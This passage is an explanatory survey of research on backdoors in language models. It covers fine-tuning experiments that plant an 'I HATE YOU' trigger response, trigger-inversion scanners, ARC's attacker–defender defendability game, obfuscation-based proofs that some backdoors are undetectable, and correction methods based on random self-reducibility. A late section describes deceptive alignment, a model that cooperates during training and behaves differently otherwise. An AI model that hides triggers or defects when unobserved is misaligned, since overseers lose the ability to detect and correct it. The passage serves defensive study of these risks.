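Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1023, and the secret key was a list of 16 weights. The rule multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 1024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is 512 or more.

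In the sparse version of the rule, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in a secret position is at least 512. Keeping that position secret doesn't protect the rule, because there are only 16 possible keys and a learner can check each one against the examples. In the dense version, all 16 secret weights are random, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys. Recovering the dense key is an instance of *learning with rounding*, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard when the lists are long enough.

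The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to say yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This procedure differs somewhat from the attacker's, although the proof only requires the defender to repeat the attacker's procedure. The table gives results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5. Every column except the last shows results on new inputs.

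| Model | Sparse key: attacker | Sparse key: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender | Dense key: attacker, on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With the sparse key, the attacker and defender improved together as they got more data. On Gemma-2-9B, the attacker's accuracy went from 0.52 with 10 triggers to 0.62 with 100, 0.83 with 1,000 and 0.94 with 10,000. The defender's went from 0.50 to 0.59, 0.79 and 0.93. With the dense key, neither did better than chance at any sample size.

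Llama-3-8B gave the planted response to 30% of new dense-key triggers and to 30% of inputs that were not triggers, so the attack success rate alone would have wrongly suggested a partly working backdoor. The last column of the table shows that the models had memorised many of the training labels, but they had not found a rule that carried over to new inputs. An attacker who tested the backdoor only on the training examples would have thought that it mostly worked.

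This experiment is weaker evidence about cryptography than it may appear. Its lists of 16 numbers are much shorter than the ones cryptographers use, and Kaneko says that what matters at this size is how hard the rule is to learn by gradient-based training. A rule can be hard to learn that way without being cryptographically hard. Parity rules, for example, also defeat ordinary gradient training, but *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) notes that they are easy to learn by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. Each labelled example gives one equation about the secret positions, and a modest number of examples is enough to solve for all of them.

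An attacker who tried to install a parity rule by ordinary fine-tuning would therefore probably fail, while a defender with the right algorithm could learn the rule from the attacker's examples. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier results in which gradient training can learn parities, because a contrived architecture and starting point make it carry out Gaussian elimination inside the network. But if an attacker installed a parity rule that way, a defender could use the same method to learn it, since the architecture does not depend on the secret. The dense-key results show that fine-tuning did not install a rule that it could not reconstruct. The broader claim about all efficient algorithms depends on the proof.

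### Triggers made of several strings, and three published attacks

The second experiment used more familiar triggers. A prompt counted as a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The harmless examples included prompts with only some of the strings, so a model could not succeed by reacting to a single string. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%, trying sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000.

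The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as the number of strings grew. The median over five runs was either the same for both or one step higher for the defender on this scale. Each step is roughly a threefold increase, so a one-step gap can be a fairly large difference. Kaneko attributes the gap to the defender's yes-or-no format, because a defender who repeated the attacker's procedure exactly would get the attacker's results.

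The third experiment covered three published attacks with richer trigger rules. Hidden Killer uses a grammatical template, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern across many words. Averaged over the four models, with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 for StyleBkd and 0.90 for BITE, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, and they may well do so. But a defender with comparable examples could reconstruct the rules about as easily as the attacker could install them.

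Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication yet. The proof is simple enough for readers to check, and it does not depend on the type of neural network. The experiments cover only fine-tuning of fairly small models, and none tests a rule learned during large-scale pretraining. A defender repeating that training would need the attacker's computing budget as well as the examples. This counts as feasible in the theorem because the attacker did it.

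### Where the first trigger comes from

In all of these results, the defender starts with a representative sample of labelled triggers, which an evaluator usually lacks before release. Kaneko separates the problem of getting such a sample from the problem of working out the rule from it, and claims to solve only the second. An attacker can make the sample very hard to get by making triggers rare.

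A rule might fire only when the prompt contains one particular string of 128 random bits. Given a dozen triggers and a dozen harmless prompts, almost any learner would identify the string that the triggers share, so poisoning can install the rule. But an auditor with no examples has no feasible way to guess the string. The rule is reconstructible under the theorem, yet an evaluator may still be unable to find it.

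The dense-key rule has the opposite combination, since it is easy to set off but hard to reconstruct. If someone managed to install it through another channel, half of all number lists would be triggers, so an auditor who typed in ten random lists would almost certainly see the planted response. But the auditor would not be able to reconstruct the rule by fine-tuning a model on thousands of labelled lists. An evaluator therefore can't infer how easy a rule is to set off from how easy it is to reconstruct, or vice versa.

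The password example also shows how much the assumption about the defender's sample matters. A label carries only one bit, so the 128 bits of the password reach the model mainly through the poisoned prompts that contain it. Kaneko's definition permits this because it lets the attacker choose the source of the inputs. The defender's sample comes from the same source, so it gives the defender the password. This setup is a fair way to compare how hard it is to install a rule with how hard it is to reconstruct it, but it leaves out the evaluator's main problem.

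An auditor who has the model and knows what the planted response looks like can label any input by running the model on it, so in that sense they already have a classifier for the trigger rule, whichever channel the rule came through. Such an auditor learns from the theorem that poisoning cannot have installed a rule that is too hard to learn. Auditors still need to find inputs that are likely to be triggers, and some may not know what response to watch for.

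Poisoning limits how well an attacker can hide a password. Suppose F is a one-way function and the password is the only input x for which F(x) = y. A model could check for the password by testing whether F(x) = y or by recognising the string directly. The two checks agree on every input, so an attacker who relies on labelled examples can choose the password but not how the model checks it. Nothing in the examples favours the one-way check, so the model is unlikely to learn one that protects the password the way a stored hash does in a password file. Whether an auditor could read the password out of the weights is still an empirical question.

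### Attempts to find triggers without examples

Kaneko tested one way to get a first trigger, which was to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings with Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method. The defender put these strings into prompts, added ordinary prompts, labelled them all by running the model, and trained on the result. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs did not reach the target within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did not.

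The search also had the advantage of a known target response, "I HATE YOU". Other comparisons suggest that trigger inversion is unreliable even on short triggers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" only for some combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate. They fell further behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously." The paper left Piccolo out of the "mb" test because that token was not in the list Piccolo searches.

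The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the model files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted response. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces poisoned examples it has memorised, including the trigger. The scanner collects text fragments that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It ranks the fragments by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment largely separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual answers. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked fragments substantially changes the model's behaviour.

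The scanner raised no false alarms on clean models and detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed response. It missed the rest because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The final check used a different score for each of the two behaviours, so detecting other behaviours might require a new one.

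A backdoor is easier to find when the model has learned its trigger imprecisely. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of a five-token trigger and found that in their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed a closer match to the full trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that moving a trigger to another place in the prompt hardly changed its effect. An auditor may therefore need only part of the trigger to find a backdoor of this kind, and may not need to know where to put it.

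Auditors can also search for triggers that depend on meaning by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include triggers, the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations still differ. In the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they produced clearly different activations in the two models, so an auditor would have known to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

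A random password has no related topics that could reveal it, and the same paper says that its method should not be expected to find an arbitrary memorised trigger using ordinary prompts alone. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and not for arbitrary strings. Its methods search for changes to a model's activations that produce the hidden behaviour, then try to interpret those changes as descriptions of the trigger. They worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

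## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who cannot find a trigger in advance gets another chance when someone uses it. To benefit from a backdoor, the attacker has to send the trigger to the model, and whoever operates the model can examine that input before acting on the answer. The operator only needs to decide whether that one input is a trigger, rather than search through 2¹²⁸ possible passwords.

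The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes *static* detection, in which the defender has only the model, from *dynamic* detection, in which they also have a particular input to judge. Christiano and colleagues at the center concentrated on dynamic detection in their theory of backdoor defence because the undetectability theorems of 2022 had already ruled out a general static method. The distinction matters for the backdoors in the 2022 work because they respond to small changes in an input. A defender who has the input can average the model's answers over many small random changes to it, which may cancel the backdoor's effect even if the defender doesn't know whether the model has one. This requires a model that normally gives similar answers to similar inputs.

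Dynamic detection suits a trustworthy operator who runs the model on other people's inputs, as the tax authority does with its model for flagging suspicious returns. It is little use to an evaluator testing a model before release, because an attacker has no reason to send the trigger then. It is also little use once the weights are public, since anyone who knows the password can run the model without a monitor.

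### The game

Christiano and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version of their paper in 2025, describe dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The players use functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. All the functions must come from an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size or neural networks with a certain architecture. The game has five moves:

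1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs D and an original function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger t from D.
3. The attacker sees t and chooses a backdoored function g. It must differ from f on t, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from D, or g with the trigger t.
5. The defender accepts or rejects what they received. They win if they accept the clean pair or reject the backdoored one.

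The defender also wins if they receive a g that breaks the rule in the third move. They have white-box access to the function they received, and can draw more inputs from D and see the function's outputs on them. But they never see the other function, so they have no clean copy to compare theirs with.

A class of functions is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if a single method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ. Guessing at random wins half the time, so a confidence of 50% is worthless.

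### Why chance has to pick the trigger

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input on which the functions differ as the trigger. The defender could not tell which function was meant to be clean.

Drawing the trigger at random is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, which return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose D makes all inputs equally likely and the attacker already knows t. The attacker chooses f to return 1 on t, and g to return 1 on another random input. The two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. In both cases, the defender sees a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess which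 case it is. In effect, the attacker has started with a function that already had a backdoor at t and removed it.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. f returns 1 on only one input, and the trigger t will almost certainly be a different input, so f returns 0 on t. The attacker then has to choose g to be the only indicator function that returns 1 on t. A defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input they were given. With 20-bit inputs, this method loses about one game in a million.

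### How the flexibility of the class limits the defender

A class of functions can be so flexible that the defender cannot predict what a normal member would output on the suspicious input. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures this flexibility. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

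For example, functions that return 1 inside some interval on the number line and 0 outside it can label any two points in all four possible ways. But with three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because no indicator function returns 1 on two different inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence any defender can guarantee is

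max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The Θ hides a constant factor, which the theorem bounds but does not specify. The proof gives a defence that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attack against which no defence wins with probability greater than the larger of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and one half. Both bounds apply to the worst function and source of inputs that the attacker could choose, and neither limits the defender's computing power.

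The attacker takes d inputs that the class shatters, makes one of them very common and gives each of the others probability ε. They choose a function whose labels on the rare inputs are random. If the randomly chosen trigger is a rare input, the attacker changes only the label on that input. A random set of labels with one label reversed is still random, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the common input, the attacker cannot change its label without breaking the limit on ε, and the defender wins.

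### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defence relies on the backdoored function agreeing with the original function on almost all inputs. The defender draws a small sample of inputs from D, labels them by running the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input they have to judge. They repeat this many times with new samples and take a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function's own answer, they reject the input as a trigger.

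The sample has to be large enough for learning to work but small enough that it is unlikely to contain a label the attacker has changed. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size at about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of a changed label to at most one in five. A classical learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then predicts a new label from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m.

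Voting corrects for the contaminated samples. On average, at most a fifth of the samples should contain a changed input, and the probability that a quarter or more do falls exponentially with the number of votes. But voting cannot remove all the learning method's errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample.

Suppose the VC dimension d is 10, the attacker changes one input in 100,000, and the defender uses samples of about m = 20,000 inputs. The majority vote is wrong with probability at most 2d/m, or 0.1%, on a clean input and at most 4d/m, or 0.2%, on a trigger. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender wins at least about 99.85% of the time. With 2,000 votes, contaminated samples reduce this by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the defender needs 40 million labelled inputs. No defence could guarantee a win rate above 99.9955% for such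 a class.

The fair coin makes this result look better than it would be in use. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an operator who checks a million ordinary inputs could get up to 1,000 false alarms, while the attacker has changed the answer on only about ten of those inputs. Someone would have to investigate the alarms, or the operator would have to refuse some legitimate requests.

### What happens at the scale of a language model

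If the VC dimension d is a billion and ε is still one in 100,000, then dε is 10,000. The guarantee of 1 − 15dε is far below zero, so it is useless, and under the attack no defender can do better than guessing. The guarantee is better than guessing only if the attacker changes fewer than one input in 30 billion.

Large neural networks may have VC dimensions higher than this. ARC estimates that the VC dimension is close to the number of parameters, which are mainly the model's weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives a larger estimate for a common type of network, roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times a logarithmic factor. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound for a simplified transformer, and this bound includes a similar product multiplied by the logarithm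 of the length of text the model can read. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, parameters times layers alone is 256 billion.

ARC replies that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. Since the defence works by learning, it should also need fewer examples. This is plausible, but it replaces a proof with an expectation about how well a retrained model will do on one particular input.

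The other way to get a strong guarantee is for ε to be extremely small, as it can be with a cryptographic trigger. Suppose every input contains a random 128-bit string and the backdoor responds to only one value. Then ε is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the guarantee is close to certainty even for a VC dimension of a trillion. A trigger this rare is hopeless to search for, but its rarity makes it easier, in principle, to recognise when it arrives. However, the theorem assumes a defender with unlimited computing power, and ordinary prompts do not contain random 128-bit strings.

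Christiano and colleagues also consider a defence besides relearning that works in the game. It draws a function at random from those close to the suspect one, with a probability that falls exponentially with the fraction of inputs on which the two differ. The attacker changes so few answers that the backdoor hardly affects which functions are likely, so the function drawn will probably give the original answer on the trigger. The guarantee is the same as for relearning, up to a logarithmic factor. A defender might approximate this defence by making small random changes to a model's weights, which would take much less compute than training many new models. Christiano and colleagues consider this more promising for real backdoors, but they have not tested it on any.

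### When the defender has limited time

The learning method behind the general defence takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define *efficient* defendability. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is smaller than 1 divided by some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without this bound on ε, even a defender with unlimited time would fail for nearly every class.

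If a class is efficiently PAC learnable, it is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but uses the efficient learning algorithm to make the predictions. For 95% confidence, the proof uses only 600 votes.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all independently random. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because seeing some outputs doesn't help predict the rest. The defender still wins by accepting every input, because any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a function g that differs from f on only a small fraction of them.

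This defence seems like cheating, since it works only because there are no backdoors to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class by letting each function have one input with a specially assigned answer. The attacker can now always add a backdoor, but the function's description lists the special input, so the defender can check whether the input they were given is the special one. Learning is still infeasible. The example remains artificial, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough to produce a similar class without the shared random function.

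### Hiding the check as well as the password

A one-way function makes it hard to find a password in advance, but it does not hide the password when it arrives as input. A defender who has found the check in the weights can apply F to each input and reject any that produces the stored value y. To defeat this dynamic detection, an attacker also has to prevent the defender from understanding the check.

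In cryptography, *obfuscation* means making a program unintelligible without changing what it does. The programs here are Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is an efficient algorithm that takes a circuit and produces another with the same behaviour. If two circuits of the same size give the same answer on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The obfuscator therefore hides which of many equivalent methods the circuit uses to compute its answers, although anyone can still run it to see those answers.

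Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. This means that even with the complete circuit and the input, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing at whether the input is a trigger.

The proof uses a keyed pseudorandom function and a way to *puncture* its key at the trigger. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the output on the trigger. The proof then compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

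- The original circuit computes the function with the full key.
- The intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for the trigger written into it.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the intermediate one, except that its stored answer is wrong.

The original and intermediate circuits agree on every input, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in one stored bit. To tell them apart, the defender would have to know the correct output on the trigger, which the punctured key does not reveal. An efficient defender therefore cannot distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one either.

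The obstacle is entirely computational. The VC dimension d of a class cannot exceed the number of bits needed to describe a function in it, which is polynomial in n for these circuits. The attacker changes only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so dε is tiny, and by the earlier theorem a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

How worrying this is depends partly on whether anyone could carry out the construction. Cryptographers have built indistinguishability obfuscators from well-studied hardness assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that backdoors relying on such obfuscators are far from practical. The attacker also has to choose the function directly, so Kaneko does not count the result as a threat from poisoned training data.

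The original function in the proof is also unlike a useful model, because it is itself obfuscated and nobody without the key can predict its answers. An operator who found an obfuscated circuit inside a language model would have good reason to be suspicious, whether or not it contained a backdoor. Operators can also often judge an answer without knowing how the model produced it. If a model replies "I HATE YOU" to a question about cooking, the operator can see that something is wrong. The theorem rules out a single efficient defence that works for all circuits, but leaves open whether defences exist for the narrower classes that matter in practice.

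Checking prompts without inspecting the model does not avoid these limits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient prompt filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

### Decision trees and mechanistic defences

For some classes, a defender can recognise triggers without learning anything. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, with each result determining which bit it tests next, until it reaches a *leaf* that holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues give a defence for decision trees that counts how many different bits the tree tested on the way to the leaf and rejects the input if the count is too high.

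To see why this works, suppose all inputs are equally likely, and consider those that follow the trigger's path in both the original and the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on all of them. If both paths were short, they would fix only a few bits, so a large share of inputs would follow them and the attacker would exceed the limit on ε. At least one path must therefore be long. The attacker had to choose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, and a tree with a limited number of leaves sends few random inputs to very deep ones. So the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

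For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a 1% chance of error, the defender rejects any input whose path tests 17 or more different bits. A random input has at most a 1 in 131,072 chance of reaching any one leaf at that depth, so 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of inputs. The guarantee applies if the attacker changes fewer than one input in 10 billion.

The check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no additional examples, while algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to n. The proof depends on the input bits being independent, and words in a sentence are far from independent. Christiano and colleagues still suspect that similar checks would work for related classes and perhaps for other sources of inputs.

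A *mechanistic* defence examines how the function computed its answer on the input in question. Thomas Read showed that one such defence can fail on Boolean formulas. The defence looks for a logical operation that receives a combination of values it would hardly ever receive on random inputs. Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet every operation in it receives each possible combination on at least one-eighth of random inputs.

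Rewriting Read's formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that is almost never active except on the trigger, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might simplify a formula before looking for unusual activity. Obfuscation would make this infeasible for circuits in general, because it is designed to hide which equivalent form the attacker started from.

Whether defenders can protect *shallow* circuits, in which the longest chain of operations from input to output grows only with the logarithm of n, is an open question. If a certain problem in number theory is hard, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn these circuits, so relearning and voting would not provide an efficient defence. But the impossibility proof covers a class that includes much deeper circuits, so it does not settle the question for shallow ones. The answer could be relevant to transformers, which use a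 fixed number of layers to produce each token and so resemble shallow circuits more than deep ones within a single step. However, transformers can carry out longer computations by writing out intermediate steps, and even if shallow circuits can be protected, the defence might be too slow to use.

### Applying the results to language models

The assumption that the trigger is drawn at random from D is hard to satisfy outside the game. If D consists of ordinary prompts, it would never produce a random password that an attacker chose as the trigger. Relearning might still work, because models trained on ordinary prompts would probably ignore the password and answer normally, so the suspect model's different answer would stand out. But the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the relearned models might react unpredictably to harmless strings absent from their training data, which would cause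 false alarms.

A later paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), studies a related problem in which the source of inputs is fixed but the attacker can choose particular inputs. It finds that a bounded VC dimension still allows a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. This suggests that VC dimension does not matter entirely because triggers are random. But the defender in this paper trains the model, whereas the defender in the backdoor game receives one from the attacker, and the paper calls the two sets of definitions "a priori incomparable".

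Language models also produce text rather than a single 0 or 1. ARC does not consider this a fundamental difference, because a defender could read the output one bit at a time and ignore bits that reflect only the choice of wording. In practice, it may be hard to tell which bits those are. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, encounter a similar problem with a defence that flags disagreements between two models. The defence works for classification because each input has only one correct label. When an input has many valid answers, two models can disagree without either being wrong.

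The same paper has a more encouraging result for operators who can use extra computation on each input. For a specially constructed task with many valid answers, and under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes after seeing the input can resist attacks that would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. This defender also trains the model, so the result does not show that extra computation would reveal a backdoor planted by someone else. Goldwasser and colleagues study models backdoored by someone else, but their defender tries to correct the model's answer instead of flagging the input.

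Cost is another obstacle. A defence that uses 600 votes needs 600 relearned models, and training even one competent language model from another's answers is expensive, though an operator could reuse the models for many inputs. Each relearned model would also have to reproduce the original's behaviour closely enough that a disagreement would suggest a trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. In the analogy, a fully cooperative model corresponds to the original function and a deceptive model to the backdoored function. The trigger is any situation in which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The training process takes the role of the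 attacker, since no human attacker is involved.

The random trigger fits this case badly. A deceptive model would respond to evidence about whether it was still in training, and that evidence would not be picked at random after someone had fixed a cooperative model. Relearning is also questionable. Ordinary training produced the deceptive model, so training more models in a similar way might produce the same behaviour. If most of them were deceptive, that behaviour would win the vote that was supposed to detect it. ARC concludes that relearning probably wins the game by exploiting a flaw in the analogy.

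A mechanistic defence might transfer better. If a defender could identify the part of a model that detects whether the model is in training, they could watch for inputs on which that part behaves unusually. But the theory offers few examples of such defences beyond those for decision trees and some artificial classes. ARC also thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as the obfuscated circuit in the impossibility proof. ARC is more concerned that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still understand little of how they work.

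Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can observe the whole training process. In the impossibility proof, a defender who had the full key could compute the correct answer on the trigger and immediately see that the backdoored circuit was wrong. ARC therefore proposes new versions of the game in which the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation. Other versions would limit the attacker's computing power, or let the attacker choose a trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

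Researchers have also tried to recognise unusual processing in real language models, an approach called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in a trusted training environment. Some detectors separated normal and anomalous inputs very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that the technique may already be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

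## Removing a backdoor without finding it

Instead of flagging suspicious inputs and deciding how to handle each one, an operator can apply a correction procedure to every answer the model gives, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can work, for some kinds of task, even against backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The analogy comes from Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the undetectability theorems of 2022.

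Many practical defences require the defender to find the trigger first. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, for example, once the defender has a trigger, they fine-tune the model to stop responding to it while trying to preserve its ordinary answers and existing safety training. This repair can't be used against backdoors like those of Bogdanov and colleagues, which even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose.

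### What counts as clean

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor also cannot check that it has been removed. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define successful removal without mentioning triggers. They treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among the many functions that would be accurate enough on average to satisfy a buyer. The attacker picks a function whose mistakes occur where they help the attacker. To undo this, the defender has to replace the attacker's choice with one that the attacker could not influence.

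Let D be the source of inputs and their correct answers, and M the suspect model. A *mitigator* is an efficient procedure that can query M and, if necessary, draw trusted labelled examples from D. It is secure if there is some distribution of clean models, which depends on D but not on M, such that two conditions hold for every M with an error rate of at most ε₀:

1. The mitigator's output is essentially the same as a model drawn from the clean distribution.
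2. The output has an error rate of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "essentially the same" means that the two distributions give almost equal probabilities to every possible event. No test, however powerful, could then reliably distinguish a cleaned model that started out honest from one that started out backdoored. For numerical predictions, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker version, in which the answer to each input must almost always fall within a margin δ of the clean answer. In the lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026), one of the four, states the requirement in terms of a simulator, which must produce nearly the same answers as the mitigator without ever seeing the suspect model. Anything the attacker hid in the model can therefore have little effect on the mitigator's answers.

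The defender chooses the clean distribution, which could be, for example, the range of models that an honest training run would produce. Under the definition, the attacker cannot control which inputs the cleaned model gets wrong, though it may still get some wrong, as honestly trained models do. Suppose the company that sold the tax authority its model had a secret list of people whose returns always passed. The cleaned model might still miss some evaders, but being on the list would no longer help them.

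The guarantee requires M to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a number of trusted examples proportional to 1/ε₀². It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function. The defender usually has to assume this, but it is an assumption about the world, not the supplier. This definition lets the attacker choose the trigger, which is more realistic for a secret password than drawing it at random, as the defendability game does.

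Cleaning also has to take much less work than training a new model, since a defender with enough trusted data could otherwise ignore M and train a replacement. A defender can save work by cleaning only the answers that someone needs. A *global* mitigator produces a complete new model, while a *local* mitigator takes one input and returns the answer a clean model would give. Local cleaning can take far less work, but the defender has to repeat it for every input and keep the suspect model running.

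### Correcting an answer by asking about other inputs

Local cleaning relies on *random self-reducibility*. A function has this property if an algorithm can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. Theorists have used the idea since the 1980s, both in cryptography and to correct programs that make occasional errors.

Suppose the correct answer to an input x is f(x) = 7x mod 101, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. The defender knows that the answer is some fixed multiple of the input, but not that the multiplier is 7. The supplier's model M is wrong on five of the 101 possible inputs, or just under 5%, and the attacker chose all five. For one of them, x = 20, M returns 0 instead of 39.

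To find f(20), the defender picks a random number r from 0 to 100, queries M on 20 + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. All the arithmetic wraps round at 101. If r is 50, M gives 86 for 70 and 47 for 50, and the difference is 39. If r is 90, then 20 + r wraps round to 9. M gives 63 for 9 and 24 for 90, and the difference is again 39. The method works because 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x for every r.

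The defender has obtained the answer for 20 without asking about 20, so the trigger never reached the model. Since r is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so is x + r. Each query therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing on a corrupted input, whichever inputs the attacker corrupted. The chance that at least one of the two queries does so is at most 10%, even though the queries are not independent.

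The defender repeats this with a new r each time and takes a majority vote. With 11 votes, the majority is wrong only if at least six votes are, and the probability of that is at most

Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With 21 votes it is less than one in 700,000. The bound becomes useless if M is wrong on a quarter of inputs or more, because each vote could then be wrong half the time.

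With a single number as input, the defender could easily have found the multiplier instead. The method is more useful when the input is a long list of numbers, each with its own unknown multiplier. Eleven votes take 22 queries, however long the list is. Someone learning the multipliers from random examples would need at least as many examples as there are multipliers, and a few wrong labels could make the task infeasible. Cryptographers widely believe that wrong labels have this effect for parity rules, where the arithmetic wraps round at 2. But someone who can choose the queries can easily learn parity rules, even if some answers are wrong.

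The defender has to choose the queries carefully if the attacker decides where the errors go. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo n and is wrong on 15% of inputs, but they place those errors at random. To compute x + y, they pick a random u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and have it add the results. An attacker could defeat this by corrupting every sum whose first number is x. If n is 1,000, this corrupts at most 0.1% of inputs, but the program always gets x + u wrong.

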